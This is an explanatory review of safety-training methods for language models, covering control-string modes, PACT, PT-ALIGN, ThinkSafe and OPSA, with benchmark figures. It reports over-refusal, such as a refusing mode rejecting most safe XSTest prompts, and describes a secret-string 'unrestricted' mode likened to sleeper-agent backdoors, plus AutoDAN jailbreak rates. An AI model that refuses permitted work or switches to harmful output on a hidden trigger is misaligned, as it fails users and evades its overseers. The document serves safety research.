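In an extended version of the paper, Si and colleagues tested a bilingual model, trained on the English and Chinese data together, with evaluators from outside the company. Three open models voted on whether each response was safe. Two others rated how fully it answered the question, ignoring ethics, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. The combined score is the average of

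$$h_i\times s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the helpfulness of a response and $s_i$ is +1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't.

Across six sets of test prompts, the constructive mode raised safety from the starting model's 0.708 to 0.974. Helpfulness fell from 0.497 to 0.224, and the combined score rose from 0.011 to 0.197. A refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for both helpfulness and the combined score.

The helpfulness score is the sum of helpfulness from safe responses and helpfulness from unsafe ones, and the combined score is the first minus the second, so both parts can be calculated from the two scores. For the starting model, safe responses contributed 0.254 and unsafe ones 0.243, which nearly cancelled out in the combined score. For the trained model, the figures were about 0.211 and 0.014. Almost all the harmful help had gone, but helpfulness from safe responses had also fallen slightly, so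 the rise in the combined score came entirely from removing harmful help.

The starting model's HarmBench results may contain a mistake, because all three figures match those of a different model in the group's next paper to the third decimal place. The pattern is the same without HarmBench, with a small loss of safe help and a large loss of harmful help.

The HarmBench results also depend heavily on what "constructive" means. The bilingual model scored 96.00 with the company's classifier, which is possible only if at least 92% of its responses counted as safe and constructive. The outside evaluators gave its HarmBench responses an average helpfulness of 0.029. These results are compatible because a response that explains why a request is dangerous and suggests something lawful counts as constructive under the company's rule but barely answers the question, so it gets almost no credit for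 helpfulness.

### Modes that leak

The strings don't control the model perfectly. Si and colleagues ran the English model in each mode on the five English test sets and used the company's classifier to label the responses.

| Mode switched on | Constructive | Harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unrestricted | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

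The unrestricted mode gives the wrong kind of answer most often, producing constructive answers almost a third of the time. Si and colleagues point out that many of these answers came from the safe prompts in XSTest, for which there may be nothing harmful to write. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, 71% of unrestricted responses were harmful. The rate across all XSTest prompts was 50%, which implies that about a third of the safe prompts also drew a harmful response, even though they didn't ask for one.

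The refusing mode has the opposite fault. It refused 84% of the prompts in XSTest, where more than half the prompts are safe. Even if it refused every unsafe prompt, it must also have refused about 70% of the safe ones. This matters less if the operator switches the mode on only for prompts that are really harmful, but then the model depends on the moderation system to label prompts.

*MOSAIC* (2026), a later method that also uses control tokens, deals with this problem during training. On harmless prompts, it trains the model with the tokens switched on to match the probabilities of the same frozen model without them. The tokens should then change the response only when a prompt breaks an active rule.

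### An unrestricted mode in the weights

Anyone who learns the right string and can edit the system prompt can get unrestricted answers. Si and colleagues keep the strings on the server, where ordinary users can't see them. In their tests, the bilingual model also stayed mostly safe without the right string. Its English score fell from 97.45 to 90.83 with random strings and to 93.97 with no system prompt. Both scores are well above the starting model's, even though a third of the safety training data consisted of unrestricted responses.

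A leaked string is a more serious problem, and these tests don't cover it. The link between string and behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so replacing a leaked string would take more training and be harder than changing a password.

Si and colleagues compare their model with "sleeper agents", models that other researchers trained to turn harmful when a hidden trigger appears. They argue that theirs is different because its operator knows about the strings and can audit their use. This does change who controls the trigger, but the mechanism is much the same, and an outsider testing the model without the string could easily miss the harmful mode.

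Qihoo 360 decided not to release the full model because of the unrestricted mode. It released a variant, TinyR1-S-8B, that keeps the constructive and refusing modes and adds one called "adhere" for general requests. The variant replaces the secret strings with plain-text instructions such as "Safety Mode: Positive", according to the project's code repository, *LLMs-Safety-Control*. The company used the same instruction in a larger model, *MergeR1-32B*.

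The outside evaluators' results don't fully support the repository's claim that TinyR1-S-8B exposes only safe behaviours. In constructive mode, the model averaged 0.967 for safety and had the best combined score of any model tested, 0.205. In adhere mode, it scored 0.624 for safety and did worse than the original Qwen3-8B on all six sets of prompts. The company intends that mode for requests unrelated to safety, but anyone who runs the model can choose it. Withholding the full model also offers limited protection, since the template and training code are public and Qwen3-8B is free to download.

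### From one mode per deployment to one decision per prompt

A string sets the same mode for every prompt, which doesn't suit some products. A medical assistant, for example, should explain how morphine relieves pain but shouldn't help anyone make fentanyl. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore had Qwen3-8B identify the risk before responding. Their system, PACT, writes a short piece of reasoning and a risk label, then looks up whether the policy for that label is to comply, guide the user towards something safer, or refuse. Operators can write rules for milder risks, but the rules for the most serious ones, such as child exploitation and biological weapons, take priority.

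Training again used data written by Qwen3-8B. When the researchers left out the labelling step, the average safety score fell from 0.959 to 0.927, and the score for following custom policies fell from 0.557 to 0.234. Writing the label down also lets researchers find mistakes. But the labels come from Qwen3-8B, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong label leads directly to the wrong action.

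PACT also shows that refusals can make a model safer but less helpful. Switching its rules for grave risks from "refuse" to "guide" lowered its safety score from 0.984 to 0.959, but raised helpfulness from 0.169 to 0.259 and the combined score from 0.140 to 0.201.

### PT-ALIGN pushes the harmful text away

In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) also have a model write safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. But their method, PT-ALIGN, trains the model never to produce the harmful ones.

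The researchers start with ten risk categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The model divides each category into topics and writes instructions designed to draw out harmful answers. A person begins a rule for safe answers and another for toxic ones, and the model completes both. The model then answers every instruction under each set of rules, guided by worked examples. The main experiment, on Meta's pretrained LLaMA2-13B, used 16,020 instructions with two answers each.

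For a safe answer with tokens $p_t$ and a toxic one with tokens $n_t$, PT-ALIGN minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_t\log P_\theta(p_t)+\lambda\sum_{t\ge t^*}\log\big(1-P_\theta(n_t)\big)\right),$$

where each probability depends on the instruction and the tokens so far. The first sum is ordinary SFT on the safe answer. The second, called unlikelihood training, penalises the model for giving a high probability to toxic tokens. A toxic token with probability 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the sum before weighting, and one with probability 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The penalty starts at $t^*$, the first position where the two answers differ, so the model isn't punished for opening words that they share. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.4.

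Xu and colleagues compared this with training on the safe answers alone. On an automatic scale where higher means more harmful, LLaMA2-13B started at 2.21. Training on the safe answers alone lowered the score to 0.43, and adding the toxic ones lowered it to 0.30, so most of the improvement came from the safe answers.

The toxic answers seemed to help more with usefulness. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy on the helpfulness questions fell from 81.4% to 76.3% after training on safe answers alone, and stayed at 81.4% when the toxic ones were included. But that category has fewer than 60 questions, so the gap is only three questions. All the training prompts were meant to be harmful, so the model may also have learned to refuse harmless requests. The researchers didn't run a test for this, such as XSTest.

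AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak wording, succeeded 29.37% of the time against LLaMA2-13B, 5.06% against Meta's chat version and 0.51% after PT-ALIGN. DPO on the same pairs of answers reduced harmfulness much less than PT-ALIGN did, lowering the score only to 1.12. DPO worked better at Qihoo 360, possibly because it followed a round of SFT on constructive responses.

The comparison in PT-ALIGN keeps the safe answers fixed, so it tests whether also training on harmful text helps. It can't explain the jump to 93.03 in the Qihoo 360 experiment, where the model had not trained on any harmful responses.

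### Where the six inputs came from

Qwen3-8B wrote its safety responses under rules made by people. The English policy came from NVIDIA. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of 12 main risk categories from existing industry frameworks, then added nine finer ones based on what 12 human annotators had written about cases that didn't fit. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Si and colleagues use a version with 14 categories, each with guidance on what the model may and may not do. The NVIDIA project also supplied one of their five English test sets.

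For Chinese, the researchers used the categories in an official standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, without detailed guidance on acceptable answers. Qwen3-8B therefore had to rely more on what it had already learned about those norms.

PT-ALIGN needed fewer than 50 human annotations. That count excludes the ten example instructions and the safe and toxic example answers, which another AI model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote with its safety settings adjusted.

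| Input | Qihoo 360 experiment | PT-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | NVIDIA's safety dataset for English; a separate set for Chinese | The starting model, from ten examples by Gemini |
| Prompt labels | Qwen3-8B, implicitly and without a check | None; every prompt is harmful by design |
| Rules | The AEGIS 2.0 taxonomy and a Chinese official standard | Categories from OpenAI and Meta; answer rules begun by a person and completed by the model |
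| Responses | Qwen3-8B for safety; existing datasets for general conversation | The starting model, guided by examples from Gemini |
| Filter | No judge; the instruction determines each response's label | Rules that remove duplicate and low-quality prompts |
| Final evaluation | Qihoo 360's own classifier, then five open models | Public benchmarks, an automatic harm score and AutoDAN attacks |

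## ThinkSafe: a model told to refuse writes its own refusals

Qihoo 360's template relies on Qwen3-8B to identify risky prompts. ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, does not leave that step to the model. It instructs the model to refuse each harmful prompt, a technique called refusal steering, and then trains it to produce the same reasoning and refusal without the instruction. Lee and colleagues later added a mathematical argument for why training on self-written refusals should change a model less than training on a teacher's.

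### Refusals that reasoning training weakened

ThinkSafe is for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason like this can weaken its refusals. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a version that DeepSeek had trained further on long chains of thought. GPT-4o judged the original model's response safer in 45.7% of 350 comparisons, and the reasoning version's in 32.3%.

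The ability to refuse seems to survive, though. When Jiang and colleagues made a smaller DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-7B, skip its reasoning by starting each response with an empty thought, its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* reports that a brief reminder to think safely also works if it comes early in the reasoning.

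Lee and colleagues therefore suppose that these models can still recognise harm, but that their training to follow instructions suppresses the refusal. *SafeKey* (2025) describes cases in which R1-Distill-8B began by thinking about safety but still answered the harmful question.

### From a labelled prompt to a training example

ThinkSafe takes its prompts, and the labels marking them as harmful or benign, from the SafeChain dataset rather than from the starting model. To build SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, split equally among plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain benign and disguised benign prompts. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each prompt five times, and the researchers kept only prompts for which Llama Guard judged all five answers safe. About 45% of the final 40,000 prompts are harmful. This screening by an outside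 model probably removed some of the hardest prompts before ThinkSafe began.

The researchers put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the starting model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. Benign prompts get no instruction, so the copy answers them as it normally would. Llama-Guard-3 checks both sets of responses, and the researchers discard any it marks as unsafe.

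ThinkSafe then removes the instruction and runs ordinary SFT on what remains. This is context distillation again, but the context is much shorter than Anthropic's fourteen conversations and is used only with the harmful prompts.

The filter rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's. The highest rejection rate was 12.86%, for R1-Distill-1.5B. Refusal steering therefore usually works on these prompts, but the filter can't detect a wrong prompt label, as with the locked car question.

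In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, blunt instructions to refuse worked best. Moving the instruction to the end of the prompt made little difference. When the model was asked to evaluate the risks or examine the intent behind the question before refusing, training on its responses left it more harmful.

### The closest acceptable distribution

Safety training should stop harmful responses and change as little else as possible. Lee and colleagues formalize this goal as finding the distribution closest to the starting model in KL divergence, among all distributions containing only responses that the filter accepts.

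Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to some prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability of the responses that the filter accepts. Deleting the rejected responses and dividing the rest by $\alpha$ gives the filtered distribution, $p^+(y)=p(y)/\alpha$. Now take any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses. For those responses $p=\alpha p^+$, so

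$$D_{KL}(r\|p)=\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^+(y)}=-\log\alpha+D_{KL}(r\|p^+).$$

The term $-\log\alpha$ does not depend on $r$, and $D_{KL}(r\|p^+)$ is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+$. The model's own filtered responses are therefore the acceptable target with the smallest divergence.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful prompt with probability 0.80, refuses curtly with probability 0.05, and refuses with reasons with probability 0.15. The filter keeps both kinds of refusal, so $\alpha=0.20$ and the unavoidable KL divergence is $-\ln 0.20$, or 1.61 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The table compares three ways to build the training data.

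| | Starting model | Filtered only | Steered and filtered | Teacher, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses curtly | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Refuses with reasons | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Divergence from starting model | 0 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 2.56 |

Steering adds 0.14 nats by changing the mix of refusals. The teacher in this example adds 0.95 nats because it is far more likely than the student to give curt refusals.

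Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of response $y$. If $w$ were the same for every acceptable response, their shares would not change and steering would add no divergence. In general, the added divergence is at most $\log(1+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of $w$ across the accepted responses divided by the square of its mean. Suppose steering raises the probability of each kind of refusal to 0.48. Curt refusals become 9.6 times as likely and reasoned ones 3.2 times, so $V=1/3$ and the bound is $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29 nats. The actual added divergence is 0.14 nats.

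The full comparison also includes benign prompts. If $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts, the teacher's divergence exceeds ThinkSafe's by

$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h-\lambda H,$$

where $G_b$ and $G_h$ are what the teacher adds on benign and harmful prompts, and $H$ is what steering adds. ThinkSafe adds nothing on benign prompts because the model answers them without an instruction. Take $\lambda=0.45$ and $H=0.14$. Even a teacher whose refusals matched the student's perfectly would then be further away if its benign answers added more than about 0.12 nats. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so another model's answers would almost certainly differ by more than that. But length can increase $H$ too, and the theorem puts no limit on $V$. The low perplexity of ThinkSafe's data is better evidence that the distortion is small in practice.

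Low divergence doesn't guarantee a good target. Llama-Guard-3 determines which responses count as acceptable, so the target includes any harmful responses it misses. And if a model's refusals are mostly curt, the refusals in its filtered distribution will be too.

The trained model may also differ from the target. If $\delta$ is the divergence from the target to the trained model, the chance that the model gives a response the filter would reject is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. This bound is about 10% when $\delta$ is 0.1 but 63% when it is 1, and the proof doesn't show that training on a finite dataset makes $\delta$ small. The argument also applies only to prompts like those in the training data, so it doesn't show that a model trained on SafeChain's prompts keeps its skill at competition mathematics, which has to be tested.

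### Results on nine models

Lee and colleagues trained six sizes of Qwen3 and three of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four math and science benchmarks. All figures are percentages, measured before and after training.

| Starting model | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.44 → 40.37 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 44.95 → 43.97 |
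| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.66 → 28.74 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 64.87 → 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21 → 9.63 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.47 → 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05 → 9.14 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.08 → 78.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.90 → 6.31 | 1.6 → 2.4 | 82.56 → 82.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.71 → 10.47 | 1.6 → 4.4 | 82.69 → 82.85 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.28 → 52.99 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.77 → 57.30 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.98 → 40.20 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.18 → 69.61 |
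| R1-Distill-8B | 52.33 → 27.08 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.68 → 67.57 |

The larger Qwen3 models became much safer with almost no downside. The smallest models improved much less, and a shortage of refusals can't be the reason. When told to refuse, Qwen3-0.6B wrote an acceptable response to 95% of the harmful training prompts. After training, without that instruction, it still responded harmfully to 40% of HarmBench prompts and 38% of prompts from WildJailbreak, the source of its training prompts.

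The reasoning gains on Qwen3-4B and 8B are somewhat doubtful. All five rival training methods also raised the 8B model's score, including one that used only 400 examples. Before training, the 8B model scored 85.28% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely above the 1.7B model's 84.31%. Formatting errors in its answers may have lowered its score, and almost any further training could fix those. It is safer to conclude that ThinkSafe preserved reasoning than that it improved it.

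### Against data from external teachers

SafeChain is the closest comparison to ThinkSafe because it uses the same prompts, number of passes through the data and filter. The two differ only in the source of the responses and the steering. Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 4.47% to 38.95%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 0.32%.

A mismatch in style is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Lee and colleagues name the teacher as DeepSeek-R1, but Jiang and colleagues say it was the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which gave safe responses to only 55.3% of StrongReject prompts. Qwen3-8B was already far safer than its teacher. Although Llama Guard had passed every response in the dataset, the student probably picked up the teacher's tendency to engage with harmful requests. The result is a good reason to avoid this teacher, but weaker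 evidence against teachers in general.

*STAR-1* is a stronger rival. To build it, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 41,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each one using the policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored the answers on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. From the 2,368 that got full marks on all three, the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000. *SafeKey* trains on the same 1,000 examples but adds objectives that strengthen signs of safety early in the reasoning.

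Lee and colleagues compare the methods using a combined failure rate, which averages the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak with the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts. ThinkSafe had the lowest rate on every model except R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 reached 13.59% and ThinkSafe 19.09%. Most of that difference came from StrongReject, where 3.51% of STAR-1's responses were harmful, compared with 26.52% of ThinkSafe's. However, STAR-1 refused 12% of safe prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe, and scored three points lower on reasoning.

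STAR-1 does much better in its own paper. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that R1-Distill-7B gave safe responses to 99.0% of StrongReject prompts after training. In the ThinkSafe comparison, the same model trained on the same data gave harmful responses to 47.92%. The gap is probably mainly because Wang, Tu and colleagues updated all the model's weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every method they tested. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which limits how much training can change the model. A set of 1,000 examples also provides little training. Counting repeats, STAR-1's models trained on 5,000 examples over five passes, compared with about 120,000 over three passes for ThinkSafe's.

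More than half of ThinkSafe's advantage over SafePath on Qwen3-8B came from its larger dataset. SafePath opens the reasoning on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue freely. With SafePath's usual 400 examples, the model's combined failure rate was 20.65%. With ThinkSafe's full set of prompts, SafePath's rate fell to 11.50%, compared with 4.50% for ThinkSafe.

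ThinkSafe's low over-refusal is also partly due to its benign prompts, which STAR-1 lacks. When Wang, Tu and colleagues added 915 benign examples to their data, the average share of safe XSTest prompts that two models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the models' average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Swapping the data between model families

A larger teacher might harm a student only because its reasoning is too hard to imitate. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, write data with refusal steering, then trained each on the other's data. Safety sometimes improved, by 14.3% for the R1 model, but reasoning got worse in both models, falling by 22.6% in Qwen3-1.7B.

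Part of that fall may have happened because R1-Distill-1.5B reasons less well than Qwen3-1.7B, and its benign answers would have passed on its mistakes. But R1-Distill-1.5B also lost reasoning ability when it trained on data from Qwen3-1.7B, which a weak teacher can't explain. A second exchange, between Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B, had the same result. These results are the clearest support for the claim that unfamiliar data itself does damage.

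### Refusals with the reasoning removed

Refusals without reasoning make poor training data, even though R1-Distill-7B became much safer when it skipped its reasoning. Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals and kept it in the benign answers. R1-Distill-7B's combined failure rate was then 44.4%, compared with 29.5% for normal ThinkSafe and 43.7% before any training, so training on these refusals did not make the model safer. Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%.

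Lee and colleagues blame the inconsistency of training a model to reason before answering some prompts but not others. An experiment in *STAR-1* fits this explanation. Removing the reasoning from the training examples lowered R1-Distill-7B's average safety from 93.3% to 79.2%. But it raised the average from 93.8% to 97.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary assistant that doesn't normally reason before answering. Refusals seem to work best when they have the same form as the model's other responses.

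The content of the reasoning may matter less. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that several families of reasoning models already strongly encode the choice to refuse or comply at the start of their thinking. If so, much of the reasoning in a ThinkSafe example may justify a decision the instruction has already determined.

### Filtering without steering

According to the KL argument, the best target is the model's own responses after filtering, with no steering. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this on the Qwen3 models, using their strict filter, which requires five safe responses out of five. After training, Qwen3-8B had a combined failure rate of 21.3%, slightly worse than its initial 19.6%. With steering, the rate was 4.5%.

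The five-out-of-five rule explains much of this failure. Of 10,000 prompts that the model handles safely 20% of the time, like the one in the worked example, only about three would remain ($0.2^5\approx 0.0003$), compared with about 5,900 if it handled them safely 90% of the time ($0.9^5\approx 0.59$). The model then trains almost entirely on refusals it would have written anyway.

This rule changes which prompts stay in the data, but the KL argument is about which responses to keep for a given prompt. A fairer test would keep any prompt that produced at least one safe response. The model in the example would produce one within five attempts with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 0.67, and the responses kept would follow the closest acceptable distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues show that steering beats an unusually wasteful filter, but how far it beats a sensible one is unclear. Steering should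 still help on prompts that the model almost always answers, because five attempts may not produce a single refusal.

### A topic the model doesn't consider harmful

Steering is less reliable when the model has no strong tendency to refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used the ThinkSafe recipe to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Before training, the model refused only 9.47% of the manipulative requests.

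A single steered attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the prompts, compared with 0.16% for the same model in ThinkSafe. Part of the difference is that the filter here, WildGuard, checked whether each response was a refusal, while ThinkSafe's filter, Llama-Guard-3, checks only whether it is safe. Retrying with increasingly strong instructions reduced the share of prompts without an acceptable refusal to 0.20%.

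Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests to 84.75%. It also cut unsafe responses on three general test sets from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the model now refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

Adding benign examples reduced the problem, and it mattered who wrote the answers in them. In a separate comparison, models trained with SafeChain's answers refused 15.2% of safe prompts, while models trained with Qwen3-8B's own answers to practically the same prompts refused 5.2% but gave slightly more harmful responses. López-Ávila and colleagues checked the self-written answers but not SafeChain's, so authorship may not account for the whole drop in refusals.

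Examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests also helped. The researchers wrote harmless counterparts to manipulative requests, on the same subjects, and Qwen3-8B answered them normally. With these in the training data, refusals of similar harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The researchers chose where to draw the boundary, which López-Ávila and colleagues call a normative decision for whoever deploys the model.

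### Stated limits and the six inputs

Lee and colleagues expect refusal steering to fail on a pretrained model that has never had safety training, because such a model would have little hidden ability for steering to bring out. It might first need a teacher or reinforcement learning. They also accept that the filter limits the quality of the data. Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuard barely changed their results, but guard models share many weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses from reasoning models.

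The experiments cover single prompts, so they don't show how the trained models behave in long conversations or as agents that use tools. They also use LoRA, and full fine-tuning might give different results. Because training changes the model, Lee and colleagues suggest repeating the steering with the updated model to keep the data matched to it.

Compared with the two teacher datasets, ThinkSafe mainly changes who writes the responses.

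| Input | ThinkSafe | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | SafeChain, drawn from WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak | 18 existing datasets |
| Prompt labels | WildJailbreak's categories, by way of SafeChain | WildJailbreak's categories | All harmful by design; GPT-4o assigns the type of harm |
| Rules | No written policy, only the instruction to refuse | None | Eight policies by the researchers, based on those of AI companies |
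| Responses | The starting model | DeepSeek's 70B distilled model | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Filter | Llama-Guard-3 | Llama Guard, on five responses per prompt | GPT-4o, then a selection for variety |
| Final evaluation | Public test sets, with Llama-Guard-3 judging harm and WildGuard refusals | Public test sets, with Llama Guard judging harm | Public test sets, with Llama Guard judging harm |

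## On-policy self-distillation: correcting the model token by token

ThinkSafe generates its training data before training begins, so the data stays fixed while the model changes. In May 2026, Fu, Yu and colleagues proposed an alternative called OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. In OPSA, the model being trained writes a new response to each prompt, a frozen copy given a safety instruction supplies a correction at every token, and the response is then discarded.

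### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Only the frozen copy, which acts as the teacher, receives the instruction. Only the student writes a response. At each position in that response, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Let $x$ be a prompt, $c_x$ the instruction that goes with it, $y$ the student's response and $y_{<t}$ the part of it before position $t$. With $p_0$ for the frozen copy and $p_\theta$ for the student, training minimises

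$$L(\theta)=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot|c_x,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the responses that the student might write. Anthropic's context distillation minimised nearly the same quantity in 2021, but over existing text. OPSA measures it on text that the student has just written, mistakes included.

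Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into giving away their passwords, and the student begins to comply. The figures below are invented, and the divergence calculation groups all tokens except the student's chosen one into a single outcome.

| Position | Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
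| 2 | , | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3 | here | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 | is | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 40 | account | 0.60 | 0.58 | below 0.001 |

Nearly all the correction falls on "Sure" and "here". At the first position, the teacher gives 98% of its probability to other openings, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". At the third, after "Sure,", it gives most of its probability to words like "but" that can still turn the answer into a refusal. By position 40, the email is well under way, and both copies predict much the same next word.

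Training on a stored refusal can't correct the model at "here", because a stored refusal is unlikely to begin with "Sure". OPSA also trains the model to recover after a bad start.

The instruction depends on the prompt's label. For a harmful prompt, it allows only refusal and rules out safer versions, academic discussion and partial help. For a benign prompt, it tells the teacher to answer helpfully and not to refuse. If a harmful prompt is mislabeled as benign, OPSA would therefore instruct the teacher to comply, whereas ThinkSafe would give no instruction, so the error could do more damage in OPSA.

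### Forward or reverse KL

The formula above uses forward KL, with the teacher first. Using reverse KL instead can change which student looks better. Suppose the teacher divides its probability between two ways of refusing:

| First word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (can't help) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| "Sorry" | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.42 | 1.57 |
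| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Student A uses both refusals but complies 40% of the time. Student B almost never complies but rarely uses one of the refusals. Forward KL favours A because it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to a word the teacher often uses. Reverse KL favours B because it heavily penalises a student for putting probability on words the teacher avoids.

This suggests that reverse KL should suit safety training better, but Fu and colleagues didn't find that on Qwen3-0.6B. Forward KL gave the fewest harmful responses (11.8% on average) but the most refusals of harmless prompts (10.3%). An equal mixture of the two gave the most harmful responses (15.4%) and the fewest refusals of harmless prompts (6.4%), and reverse KL fell in between on both. They used the mixture for their main results because they considered refusals of harmless prompts the failure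 that users notice most.

### Why the correction falls on the first tokens

Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between the two copies at each token of 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts before training. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after the 30th. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here", and at formatting such as "Title" and bold markers.

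An instruction to refuse has the most influence before the answer has begun to refuse or comply. Once the answer contains several sentences of a harmful email, those sentences strongly determine what comes next, with or without the instruction.

Fu and colleagues argue that SFT, by contrast, applies its training signal evenly across the whole response. This somewhat overstates the difference, since SFT also has little average effect on tokens whose probabilities already match the data. They also show that a model trained with ThinkSafe stays further from the instructed teacher than one trained with OPSA, but this result was almost guaranteed because OPSA trains the student to reduce exactly this distance.

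Agreement between the student and teacher late in a response can also mean that the teacher has failed. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, had the student write the beginning of a response to a harmful prompt and the teacher write the rest. They measured how often the complete response was safe, which they call the teacher rescue rate. This rate fell sharply as the student's part got longer. The teacher often continues a harmful answer when it takes over late, and a student that learns to match the teacher there learns nothing useful about safety.

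### Choosing an instruction by its flip rate

Fu and colleagues cite *Why does self-distillation (sometimes) degrade the reasoning capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) among the evidence that on-policy self-distillation isn't automatically better than SFT. Training can stall when the extra context doesn't make the teacher better than the student.

They therefore test each instruction before training. The teacher flip rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it:

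$$\text{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{prompts that go from unsafe to safe under } c}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}.$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. The maximum here is 60%, because only unsafe answers can flip, so a model that starts out safer has a lower maximum. The flip rate can be used to rank instructions for one model, but it is of little use for comparing models. It also does not measure how the instruction affects answers to harmless prompts.

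OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, which varied in strength, length, framing, detail and the style of refusal they asked for. A short one that asked the model to "refuse silently" had a flip rate of 11% on Qwen3-0.6B and 9% on R1-Distill-1.5B. The winning instruction, which lists the ways of half-complying that it forbids, had flip rates of 77.5% on Qwen3-0.6B and 54% on R1-Distill-1.5B.

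Fu and colleagues then trained three small models with three of the instructions. Within each model, instructions with higher flip rates always led to fewer harmful responses after training. But with only three instructions, that order would occur by chance one time in six, and they had chosen these three to have low, medium and high flip rates. The weak instruction did much worse than the other two, which were often close. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the two stronger instructions left harmful response rates of about 40% and 35% on HarmBench, and each figure varied by about 9 points with the amount of benign data. The experiment shows that a very weak instruction produces a poor teacher, but not that flip rate can reliably pick the best of several good instructions.

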